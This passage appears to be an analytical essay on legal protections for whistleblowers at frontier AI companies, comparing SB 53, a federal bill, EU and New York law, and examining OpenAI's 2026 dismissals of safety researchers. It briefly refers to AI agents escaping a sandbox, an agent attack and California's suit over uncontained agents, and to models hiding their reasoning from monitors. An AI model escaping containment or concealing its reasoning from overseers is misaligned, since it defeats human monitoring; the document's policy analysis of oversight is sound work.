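- They must run a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports, open to anyone covered who believes in good faith that the company has created such a danger or broken the act.
- They must update the reporter every month on the investigation and on any action they have taken.
- They must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the reporter has accused.

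All frontier developers, large or not, must also tell covered employees about their rights. They can either post a permanent notice in the workplace and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or give every covered employee a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it.

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if they win, ask the court to make the company pay their legal fees. The employer has to meet the clear-and-convincing standard. During the case, a judge can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must also consider whether the retaliation would make colleagues afraid to speak up. An appeal does not suspend the order. Temporary relief could matter more than eventual damages, because an engineer who returns to work within weeks keeps earning equity and can still see what happens to the sandbox.

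Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that makes misleading statements, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty doesn't apply to retaliation or the failure to run an anonymous channel, so enforcement of the whistleblower sections depends largely on employees willing to sue.

No court is publicly known to have ruled on those sections in their first eleven months. The best-known complaint under SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project, which in February 2026 accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received from covered employees, which should give the first indication of whether anyone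 uses the law.

### How the companies' policies compare

OpenAI's policy invites many more concerns than SB 53 protects. An engineer can report a good-faith concern about $50 million of damage to the Integrity Line, but the statute doesn't require the company to accept such a report. If a manager then retaliated, the engineer might have only OpenAI's own promise to rely on. Employees could reasonably but wrongly assume that the law protects any concern the company asks them to report.

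For reports covered by SB 53, the law requires more than OpenAI's policy promises. It requires monthly updates, which the policy doesn't promise. The policy also lets Compliance decide whether a safety concern should go to the board, while SB 53 requires covered reports to reach the directors within a quarter. Neither the law nor the policy sets a deadline for dealing with an urgent danger.

Anthropic's reporting policy applies to its Responsible Scaling Policy, while SB 53 applies to its Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may not violate the statute, although a false public statement about it might. This may explain AIWI's doubts about Anthropic's assurance of legal protection. An employee would need to check both documents.

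SB 53 also only partly addresses the objection that Anthropic's president is the chief executive's sister. If an employee accused the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the law would not require the company to send him the quarterly report, but his sister, Daniela Amodei, would still receive it.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide who report an AI-related breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

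Under the bill, a worker could go to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to act. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could ask for a jury trial in federal court if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. A successful whistleblower would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force the worker into arbitration first.

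The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal government employees, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Federal courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post in 2003 that a shortage of officers was making a busy parkway dangerous. Her agency dismissed her, and in 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that her warning was protected. Chambers could point to a road with too few officers and a rising number of accidents. The engineer has no accidents to cite but can name the sandbox, the open connection and the hour when the test will start, which is probably specific enough.

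The words before that standard are more troublesome because they require a failure to respond appropriately. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a generally favourable analysis for AIWI, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that no other federal whistleblower law has this requirement. The employee would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and the employer could cite almost any response as a defence. The phrase could especially weaken protection for first warnings. When the engineer first messages the manager, the company has arguably not had a chance to respond, so it may not yet have failed to do so. The engineer could reply that approving a test with an open connection was itself the failure, but it would be simpler for Congress to delete the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend.

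The bill also covers breaches of federal law but not state law, so an employee who reported a violation of California's SB 53 would need to rely on that state's protections, unless the same facts also revealed a substantial and specific danger.

Gitau and colleagues worry that double back pay may not include equity. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the non-equity portion, double back pay for a year would be between $480,000 and $620,000, less than the $1 million of unvested shares in the earlier example of an engineer who leaves. Courts have sometimes awarded damages for lost equity, but in *Shah v. Skillz* a court held that stock options are not wages. They propose that the bill mention equity explicitly.

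### Congress and pre-emption in December 2026

The bill has stalled despite support from both parties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment adds protection for contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covers them.

In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that a single objection can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). At the start of December members of Congress were still negotiating additions to the defence bill, so the amendment's outcome was undecided. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse,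 and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The Great American AI Act would combine whistleblower protections with incident reporting and outside audits of frontier AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under the draft, federal law would also override some state laws for three years. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that this clause applies to laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

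Under that clause, SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive. A company could argue that the ban regulates AI development, but an employee could answer that it regulates employment. The duty to follow a published safety framework would be much harder to save. Without that duty, employees could no longer report a company's breach of its framework as a violation of California law, so pre-emption could remove much of their protection even if the whistleblower provisions stayed intact. If the federal act imposed a similar duty, employees could report a breach of that instead, because California's general labour law also covers violations of federal law.

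In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding funds from states that have them (Lau, Tolentino et al., 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such an order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so SB 53 remained in force in early December 2026. The federal whistleblower bill was still a proposal at that time.

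Pre-emption also looks less likely than it did in June. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, to override only state AI laws less strict than the Act itself. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. This version could leave SB 53 in place as a minimum or replace it with something stronger, depending on how Congress measured strictness.

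### The European Union and New York

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers a wider group than any of the American laws. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, volunteers, job applicants and former staff who learn about a breach through work, as well as colleagues who help them. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A person can also report directly to the authorities.

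If someone suffers harm at work after making a report, EU law presumes that the employer retaliated unless the employer proves otherwise. A whistleblower can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or immediately if the public is in imminent danger. The engineer might meet the imminent-danger condition if a test were due the next morning.

The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A weak containment check could breach that broad duty even if no rule mentions sandboxes. The directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules as a breach, so an employee doesn't always need to identify a violation of a specific rule.

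The engineer's case would still be arguable. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but the European Commission interprets the duty to reduce systemic risk as applying throughout a model's life, including development. An employee in San Francisco would also struggle to use the directive against an American employer, because the national laws implementing it mainly govern work in Europe.

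People anywhere can send information to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Its reporting tool, which opened in November 2025, accepts anonymous messages in any official EU language and lets staff reply through a secure inbox. The directive's protections did not apply to the AI Act until eight months after the tool opened. An American employee can use the tool anonymously but still does not gain a European right to sue by reporting.

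New York has the American law that best fits the engineer. Since January 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has protected employees who disclose a practice they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it protects reports to a supervisor or a public body. Whistleblowers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as when they reasonably fear the employer will destroy evidence. Someone who suffers retaliation can ask a jury for lost pay and, if the employer acted maliciously, punitive damages.

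Two engineers who work on the same sandbox, one in New York and one in San Francisco, could therefore send the same warning and have very different rights.

### The engineer's warning under each law

Suppose the engineer reports the open connection to the manager and then to a government agency. The engineer expects about $50 million of damage if the agent escapes. Nobody has broken a law, a regulation or the company's framework, and the company has told investors nothing about its sandboxes.

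| Law | Does it protect the engineer? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| California's general labour law | No | Reason to believe that the company broke a law, including SB 53's duty to follow its framework |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | A false statement to investors about containment, at a listed company |
| Dodd-Frank | No | Evidence of a securities violation, and a report to the SEC |
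| SB 53 | No | A covered job, and a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage |
| New York's labour law | Probably, if the engineer works there | A court that finds the danger too speculative |
| EU directive | Possibly, if the engineer works in the EU | A court's view of whether the AI Act covers the test |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Probably | A finding that the company responded appropriately |

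If the framework promised a sealed sandbox, the engineer would have a violation of SB 53 to report and would be protected in California without any change in the law. Employees at large developers therefore have good reason to read the framework before they describe a concern, and to name the promise they think the company has broken.

None of these laws would make the company postpone the test at nine the next morning. They govern what the company may do to the engineer afterwards, so even the strongest makes a timely correction more likely only by making the engineer more willing to speak up.

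### Objections to wider protection

Bullock and Arnold accept that a law with too broad a scope could let disgruntled employees give valuable technical information to competitors. They reply that the federal bill protects only reports made inside the company or to appropriate officials, so it would not protect someone who sends model weights to a rival or a newspaper. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets before passing a report to another part of government.

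That reply works less well for AIWI's proposal to protect disclosures to the public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Gitau and colleagues would exclude classified information, but a method for getting past a model's safeguards may be dangerous without being classified. A statute, like a contract, could avoid most of this risk by limiting protection for public disclosures to non-technical facts.

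The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law can't be sure of that immunity, so a new statute protecting reports of such dangers would need to extend the immunity to them.

Extending protection to contractors and evaluators might lead companies to let fewer outsiders in, because companies routinely end contracts and would have to justify each decision with clear and convincing evidence. Giving more evaluators access could improve safety more than strengthening the rights of the few who already have it. However, Gitau and colleagues point out that evaluators often work under a partnership, not a paid contract, so even the federal bill's protection for independent contractors may not cover them. If it doesn't,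 an evaluator who saw a company hide a bad test result would have no protection against that company.

The history of Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that narrow definitions leave whistleblowers unprotected. Senators Chuck Grassley and Patrick Leahy, who helped write the law, complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the law also covered employees of a listed company's contractors. Federal contractor law has long protected people who don't work directly for the government. The fear that evaluators will lose access is still reasonable, but Congress could reduce it by protecting evaluators from punishment for reporting without giving them a right to contract renewal.

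Critics can also object that nobody knows what a "substantial and specific danger" from AI is, so a company can't tell which complaints are protected and might find it difficult to fire an employee with a far-fetched theory of disaster. Bullock and Arnold think the standard would probably exclude highly speculative future harms, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have decades of experience with it. That experience comes mostly from dangers people can observe, such as an understaffed road, so early AI cases would be hard to predict. A fixed threshold like SB 53's is no clearer in practice, because an engineer would have to guess whether an attack that has never happened would do more than $1 billion of damage.

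The reasonable-belief standard makes uncertainty about the risk less of a problem, because a court would only have to decide whether someone who knew what the engineer knew could sensibly have been worried. It would not have to decide whether the engineer's estimate of one in fifty or the colleague's one in ten thousand was right. A company that disagreed with the engineer could still run the test, and would break the law only if it punished the engineer for asking.

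## Dismissals, information-handling rules and proof of retaliation

Companies rarely admit that they dismissed someone for raising a concern. Suppose the engineer with the leaky sandbox cannot get the manager to act and sends a screenshot of the configuration to an outside evaluator from a personal phone. Two weeks later, the company dismisses the engineer for sending restricted data through an unapproved app. The engineer did break the rule, but the dismissal letter would look the same whether the company cared about the rule or wanted an excuse.

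### Why motive is hard to prove

An employer can also have both motives at once. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), an Ohio school board had declined to renew a teacher's contract because he had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress and had made obscene gestures at pupils. The US Supreme Court held that even if the constitution protected the call, the board could win by showing that it would have made the same decision if he had not made it. Otherwise a bad employee could prevent dismissal by criticising the employer. The principle is fair, but it requires a court to work out what managers would have done if the employee had kept quiet, and the managers are the main witnesses.

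Comparison with colleagues who broke the same rule can help prove retaliation, though a dismissed employee usually doesn't know who they are. If many people break a rule and the company punishes only its critics, it is probably punishing criticism. Suppose forty people have used an unapproved app, eight of them are known critics, and the company dismisses three people, all critics. If it had picked three of the forty at random, the chance of that result would be about 0.6%. But if the company was investigating contact with a particular outsider, and only twelve people had messaged that person, including all eight critics, the chance rises to about 25%, which is very weak evidence of retaliation. People who worry about safety are more likely to know outside safety researchers, so the choice of comparison group can decide the case.

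The time between an employee raising a concern and being dismissed is weaker evidence about retaliation than it looks. A dismissal within a week is suspicious, and in 2001 the Supreme Court thought that a gap of twenty months suggested no connection at all. But if an employee raises concerns every few weeks, any dismissal will come soon after one, even if the two are unrelated. A vindictive manager can also wait for the employee to make a mistake, so a long gap doesn't rule out retaliation.

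The employer holds most of the evidence that could prove retaliation, including managers' messages and records of how it treated other employees who broke its rules. Employees typically lose access to company systems when they are dismissed, and copying files beforehand may be misconduct. Even a state government can struggle to get records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its failure to contain its agents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

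### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang, on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Both men worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

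The dismissals followed a leak to The Information, which reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began an inquiry, and according to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, of being the source. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, describes what happened next.

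METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the attack, and Korbak had communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni had sent Greenblatt a proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni said he had removed company secrets first and had OpenAI's permission to discuss the subject with Greenblatt. In September, security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

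Each of the three gave a different account of the reason:

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and contact through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove her access almost a year earlier, and reported a sensitive email she opened by mistake |

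All three said they received no written explanation. Korbak believed that OpenAI actually fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's directors and safety bodies. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that they denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to protect open discussion with outside safety researchers. The Associated Press (2026) noted that the letter also described how Balesni carefully removed sensitive details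 from material before sharing it.

OpenAI replied the next day that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (full statement in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). KJZZ reported that OpenAI told NPR each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

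### What the public evidence supports

Neither side disputes that there was a leak inquiry, that some of the three used Signal with disappearing messages, or that all three had pressed OpenAI on safety. They disagree about whether any of the three shared confidential information outside the company and why OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks they mishandled, who received it, or whether it kept other employees who did the same.

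OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate. The design of its models is among its most valuable secrets, and somebody had apparently described part of it to a reporter. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* noted that a man had been arrested weeks earlier for allegedly bugging the company's meeting rooms. OpenAI had also tolerated considerable criticism. Korbak had posted publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. According to thezvi, Wang was one of 1,386 people, many of them at other companies, who signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. If OpenAI wanted to punish criticism in general, it could have targeted many other people.

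But the disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak called them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If 60% of innocent safety researchers use them and 90% of leakers do, an investigator who thought there was a 10% chance that someone was the leaker should raise that to only about 14% after finding the setting. Greenblatt denied giving The Information confidential material, but without the deleted chats, neither he nor the researchers can easily prove what they discussed.

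OpenAI's explanation of Wang's case is especially hard to follow. Wang said she was fired over her access to the executive's email, but a spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. Both statements could be true if OpenAI objected to how she used that access. Wang said she hadn't shared the email's contents, and OpenAI has not publicly accused her of sharing them.

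Koch and his co-authors emphasised that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The dismissals also came a month after the leak and about five weeks after METR's report on the attack. Korbak had been raising concerns for months, so the timing can't show which of these events mattered.

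Contact with outsiders almost certainly played some part in the firings. Korbak and Balesni both said that OpenAI gave it as a reason, and the company's spokeswoman said that Signal was unapproved but "wasn't the sole reason". It is unclear whether OpenAI objected to how the researchers communicated, what they shared, or the safety work the contact was for. Balesni was unsure too, and wrote after the Journal's report that part of him hoped it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

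On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). As members of the minority party, they couldn't compel a reply. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and their committee chairs could then issue subpoenas.

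### Which outsiders may employees talk to?

OpenAI's January 2026 policy protects reports to government authorities and lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Disclosure to METR fits neither category well, because METR is not a government authority, but OpenAI had invited it in and assigned Korbak to help it.

Greenblatt's position was even less clear. He was METR's contractor on the Hugging Face inquiry, a senior researcher at another organisation, and a public advocate of limits on how companies design their models. An employee might have permission to discuss the attack with him but not Astra's design. The two subjects overlapped because investigators were reading the agents' written reasoning to find out what had happened, so an authorised message about the attack could end up revealing a trade secret.

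Rules about which channels employees may use cause similar problems. If an employee may share a fact with an evaluator on Slack but not on Signal, sending it on Signal breaks a security rule even though the evaluator was allowed to have it. A company can reasonably object, since it can't protect or check messages on personal phones. But if it has tolerated the practice for months, a reminder would deal with the problem and do much less harm than three dismissals. The researchers wrote that they had followed "the working norms of the time", while OpenAI called its policies clear.

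When Anthropic agreed in October to admit METR staff, it set a rule that was easier to apply. Employees should share information with them except in listed categories, such as model architectures, which Anthropic considered especially likely to leak. The engineer could apply that rule without consulting a lawyer, because a sandbox's network connection is plainly not a model architecture. The three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

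OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors left some of the uncertainty unresolved. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If only a few people know a fact, asking OpenAI to confirm it could reveal who had talked. An employee would then be taking a personal risk to share something the public might never hear.

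### Two earlier dismissals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, had been through a similar dispute with the company in 2024. By his account, which thezvi set out in *OpenAI #8* in June 2024, he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. After a serious security incident he sent it to some of the directors, and OpenAI reprimanded him. Months later it investigated him for allegedly leaking a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such drafts was normal at the time.

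Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. If this is accurate, he had unusually direct evidence of motive. Under the test in the Ohio teacher's case, OpenAI could not argue that it would have dismissed him anyway, because without the memo he would have received a warning. OpenAI disputed his account, telling the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

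At the same time, OpenAI dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, also for alleged leaking, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Izmailov is not known to have sent the board a memo, so his dismissal gives some support to OpenAI's position by suggesting that the company would fire somebody for a leak alone. But nobody outside the company knows whether the two alleged leaks were equally serious. Aschenbrenner could also have been unpopular for other reasons. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that he appeared not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return.

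In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive, citing sexual discrimination against a male colleague rather than a leak. She called the allegation "absolutely false", KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, warning that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), which summarizes the Wall Street Journal's reporting. OpenAI told the Journal that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

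An outside investigator could examine the accusation that the executive discriminated against a colleague without having to decide whether ChatGPT's adult mode was dangerous. But the three researchers' alleged misconduct and their safety work involved some of the same conversations. The executive also knew what OpenAI accused her of, so she could deny it specifically. The public evidence doesn't show who was right.

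Former employees quoted by thezvi saw the October dismissals as part of a pattern. Six dismissals in two and a half years are enough to justify an inquiry, but they are a selected sample, because reporters cover the firing of a company's critics more often than the firing of an unknown engineer for copying files. An investigator would need a full list of the people who broke OpenAI's information rules, and the punishment each received, to tell whether the company treats critics more harshly.

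### How often employers retaliate

The best-known figure on retaliation comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had had their responsibilities significantly changed.

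The 82% is higher than the 57% to 67% that Beri and Baker found in their 30 cases, but neither figure measures the risk for an ordinary report. Dyck and colleagues could count only employees whose names were known, who are the easiest for employers to retaliate against. Their sample, like Beri and Baker's, leaves out concerns that a manager quickly resolved. The 82% is also based on the employees' allegations, and some employees may have lost their jobs for other reasons.

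Surveys of ordinary workers also cover small cases, but their results vary widely. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, found that about a fifth of US employees who reported misconduct in 2013 said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 79% in 2020. The actual rate is unlikely to have quadrupled in seven years, so changes in the survey probably explain much of the rise. No comparable figure exists for frontier AI companies.

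### Is it safer to go outside first?

According to AIWI, about 75% of successful whistleblowers to the SEC had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. These figures seem to show that telling the employer first is dangerous.

Imagine 100 whistleblowers, of whom 75 told their employer first and 25 went straight to the SEC. If 20 of the 100 suffered retaliation and 95% of those 20 had reported internally, the victims would be 19 of the 75 and one of the 25. The rates would be about 25% and 4%. The ratio does not depend on how many people suffered retaliation:

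(0.95 / 0.75) / (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3

But the 75% describes people whose information led to a successful case, while the 95% describes people who suffered retaliation, whether or not their information was useful. The calculation needs the share of internal reporters among everyone who could have suffered retaliation, and that share is unknown. The answer changes greatly with it:

| Share of all whistleblowers who reported internally first | Implied ratio of retaliation rates |
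|---|---|
| 60% | 12.7 |
| 75% | 6.3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 95% | 1.0 |

Retaliation can also cause people to go to the SEC. Someone who loses their job after telling a manager about a concern has a reason to contact the agency, while someone who gets a sensible answer does not. The SEC therefore sees far more internal reports that went badly than went well.

Employers' knowledge of who reported could explain the rest of the gap in retaliation rates. Suppose employers learn who made 90% of internal reports but only 15% of reports to the SEC, and punish 30% of the people they identify. The retaliation rates would be 27% and 4.5%, a ratio of six, even though employers were equally hostile to both groups. If so, a confidential report to a regulator is safer mainly because it hides the reporter's name. A truly anonymous internal report would offer much the same protection, but a report about a sandbox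 that only five people know about can rarely be anonymous.

Some whistleblower lawyers conclude that employees should go to a regulator before they tell their employer. This is sensible for someone with evidence that an executive lied to investors. The executive could destroy documents, the law offers more protection to people who have contacted the SEC, and an employee can usually take another week to get a lawyer's opinion if the fraud has already lasted three years.

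At eight in the evening, the engineer should tell people inside the company first, because no regulator will close the connection by nine the next morning. The engineer should also keep a record of that report without copying restricted files. If the manager refuses to act and the concern begins to look like an accusation, the engineer should see an independent lawyer, as AIWI recommends.

### The effect on colleagues

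OpenAI's dismissal of the researchers can make their colleagues more cautious even if they don't know the reason for it. They know that three people who argued openly about safety and talked to evaluators lost their jobs on the same afternoon, and that OpenAI has not said publicly which act led to the dismissals. If that raises an employee's estimate of the chance of losing their equity for speaking up from 1% to 5%, the expected cost for someone with $2 million of equity rises from $20,000 to $100,000.

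Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand, and he has an interest in showing that the dismissals did harm. Few current employees have spoken about it in public, but that could be because they are afraid or because they think OpenAI was right. A confidential staff survey, with results from before October for comparison, would be much better evidence.

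Daniel Kokotajlo had already made this complaint about OpenAI to Fortune (2024), saying that people who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI faced a "chilling effect" and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. The fear Korbak described would do more damage because it affects what evaluators can learn in private. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on.

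Dismissals for leaks deter safety reports more when the confidentiality rules are unclear. Employees who know that they may discuss everything except model architectures should not be afraid to report a missing test because a colleague was dismissed for leaking an architecture. If they don't know what the rules cover, they will also withhold information that the company never meant to protect, and evaluators will lose it. Thezvi argued that OpenAI needs to show its tolerance of dissent through actions that require some sacrifice, because it would claim to welcome criticism whether or not it did.

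### Written reasons, independent review and the burden of proof

Requiring employers to give written reasons for dismissal would be the easiest improvement. In Minnesota, a dismissed employee has 15 working days to ask for the reason in writing, and the employer must answer truthfully within ten. The employee can't sue for defamation over the answer, which removes one excuse for withholding it. A written reason makes it harder for the employer to invent a better one later and gives the employee a specific claim to dispute. It would have made Korbak's case easier to judge, because he said nobody told him what he was supposed to have communicated to METR or when.

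OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold an accusation from the person accused, though it is a good reason not to publish it. A company worried that a detailed letter would repeat the secret it is trying to protect could identify the date and recipient of the alleged disclosure, and the rule at issue, without describing the secret. A dishonest company could still give a false reason, so written reasons work best when someone independent can check them.

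An independent reviewer could see evidence that the company can't publish. In the October case, the reviewer would need to find out how many other employees used Signal with outsiders, whether OpenAI had warned any of them, and what managers had written about the three before the leak inquiry began. The board's Safety and Security Committee could appoint an outside reviewer with authority to stop a dismissal. During the review, the company could suspend the employee's access but continue full pay, which would protect its secrets without deciding the case in advance.

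Employees must also be able to talk to the reviewer safely. According to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer, staff had no confidential way to share information with the investigators looking into Altman's 2023 dismissal. If a review of the October dismissals also lacked one, colleagues who knew that others had broken the same rules would probably not come forward.

Shifting the burden of proof to the employer helps the employee because the employer has the records. If OpenAI has logs of confidential files going to an outsider, it could meet SB 53's clear-and-convincing standard. That would be much harder if its evidence were mainly that some messages had disappeared. But SB 53 would not protect Korbak's conversations with METR, because outside evaluators are not among the recipients it lists. He would have to show that his warnings inside OpenAI were protected and contributed to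 his dismissal.

Cases under the rule can also take many years. The bank UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, a research analyst, in 2012 after he complained of pressure to skew his reports. A jury found for him in 2017. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he did not have to prove the bank meant to retaliate, only that his complaint had contributed to the dismissal. In 2025 an appeals court ordered a new trial because of a phrase in the judge's instructions to the jury.

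Companies may object that a heavy burden of proof would protect real leakers, and that a spy could write a safety memo to guard against dismissal. A company can reduce this risk by recording its evidence and how it has treated similar cases before it dismisses anyone, as a careful company would anyway. The rule also doesn't prevent it from cutting off a suspect's access the same day, while it gathers proof.

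## Outside evaluators, open letters and resignations

Managers may treat a warning differently if an outsider might hear about it. Suppose the manager of the sandbox test thinks that postponing it would cost the team $50,000, but that the trouble and embarrassment would cost $1 million if an evaluator learned that the team had ignored the engineer. The manager should postpone the test if the evaluator has more than a 5% chance of finding out, even if the manager thinks the engineer is wrong.

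But the same figures give the manager a reason to keep the evaluator from finding out, and telling staff not to discuss the sandbox on Slack takes almost no effort. An outside route therefore makes managers listen only if they can't easily block it.

An outside evaluator can also give the engineer a second opinion. An evaluator who agrees makes the warning harder to dismiss as overcautious, and one who can explain why the connection is harmless prevents an unnecessary argument.

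### Embedded evaluators as a reporting route

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with continuing access to a company's staff, systems and records. Other dangerous industries have similar arrangements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees who do comparable work. They could test sandboxes and monitoring systems, read incident reports, interview staff, attend meetings and follow internal messages. The company would grant further requests unless it gave the evaluator a specific reason for refusing.

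In return, evaluators would accept strict security rules. They might work only on company laptops, take no copies off site, and wait for a set period before joining a rival. The contract would protect them from legal action over agreed work and preserve any whistleblowing rights they have.

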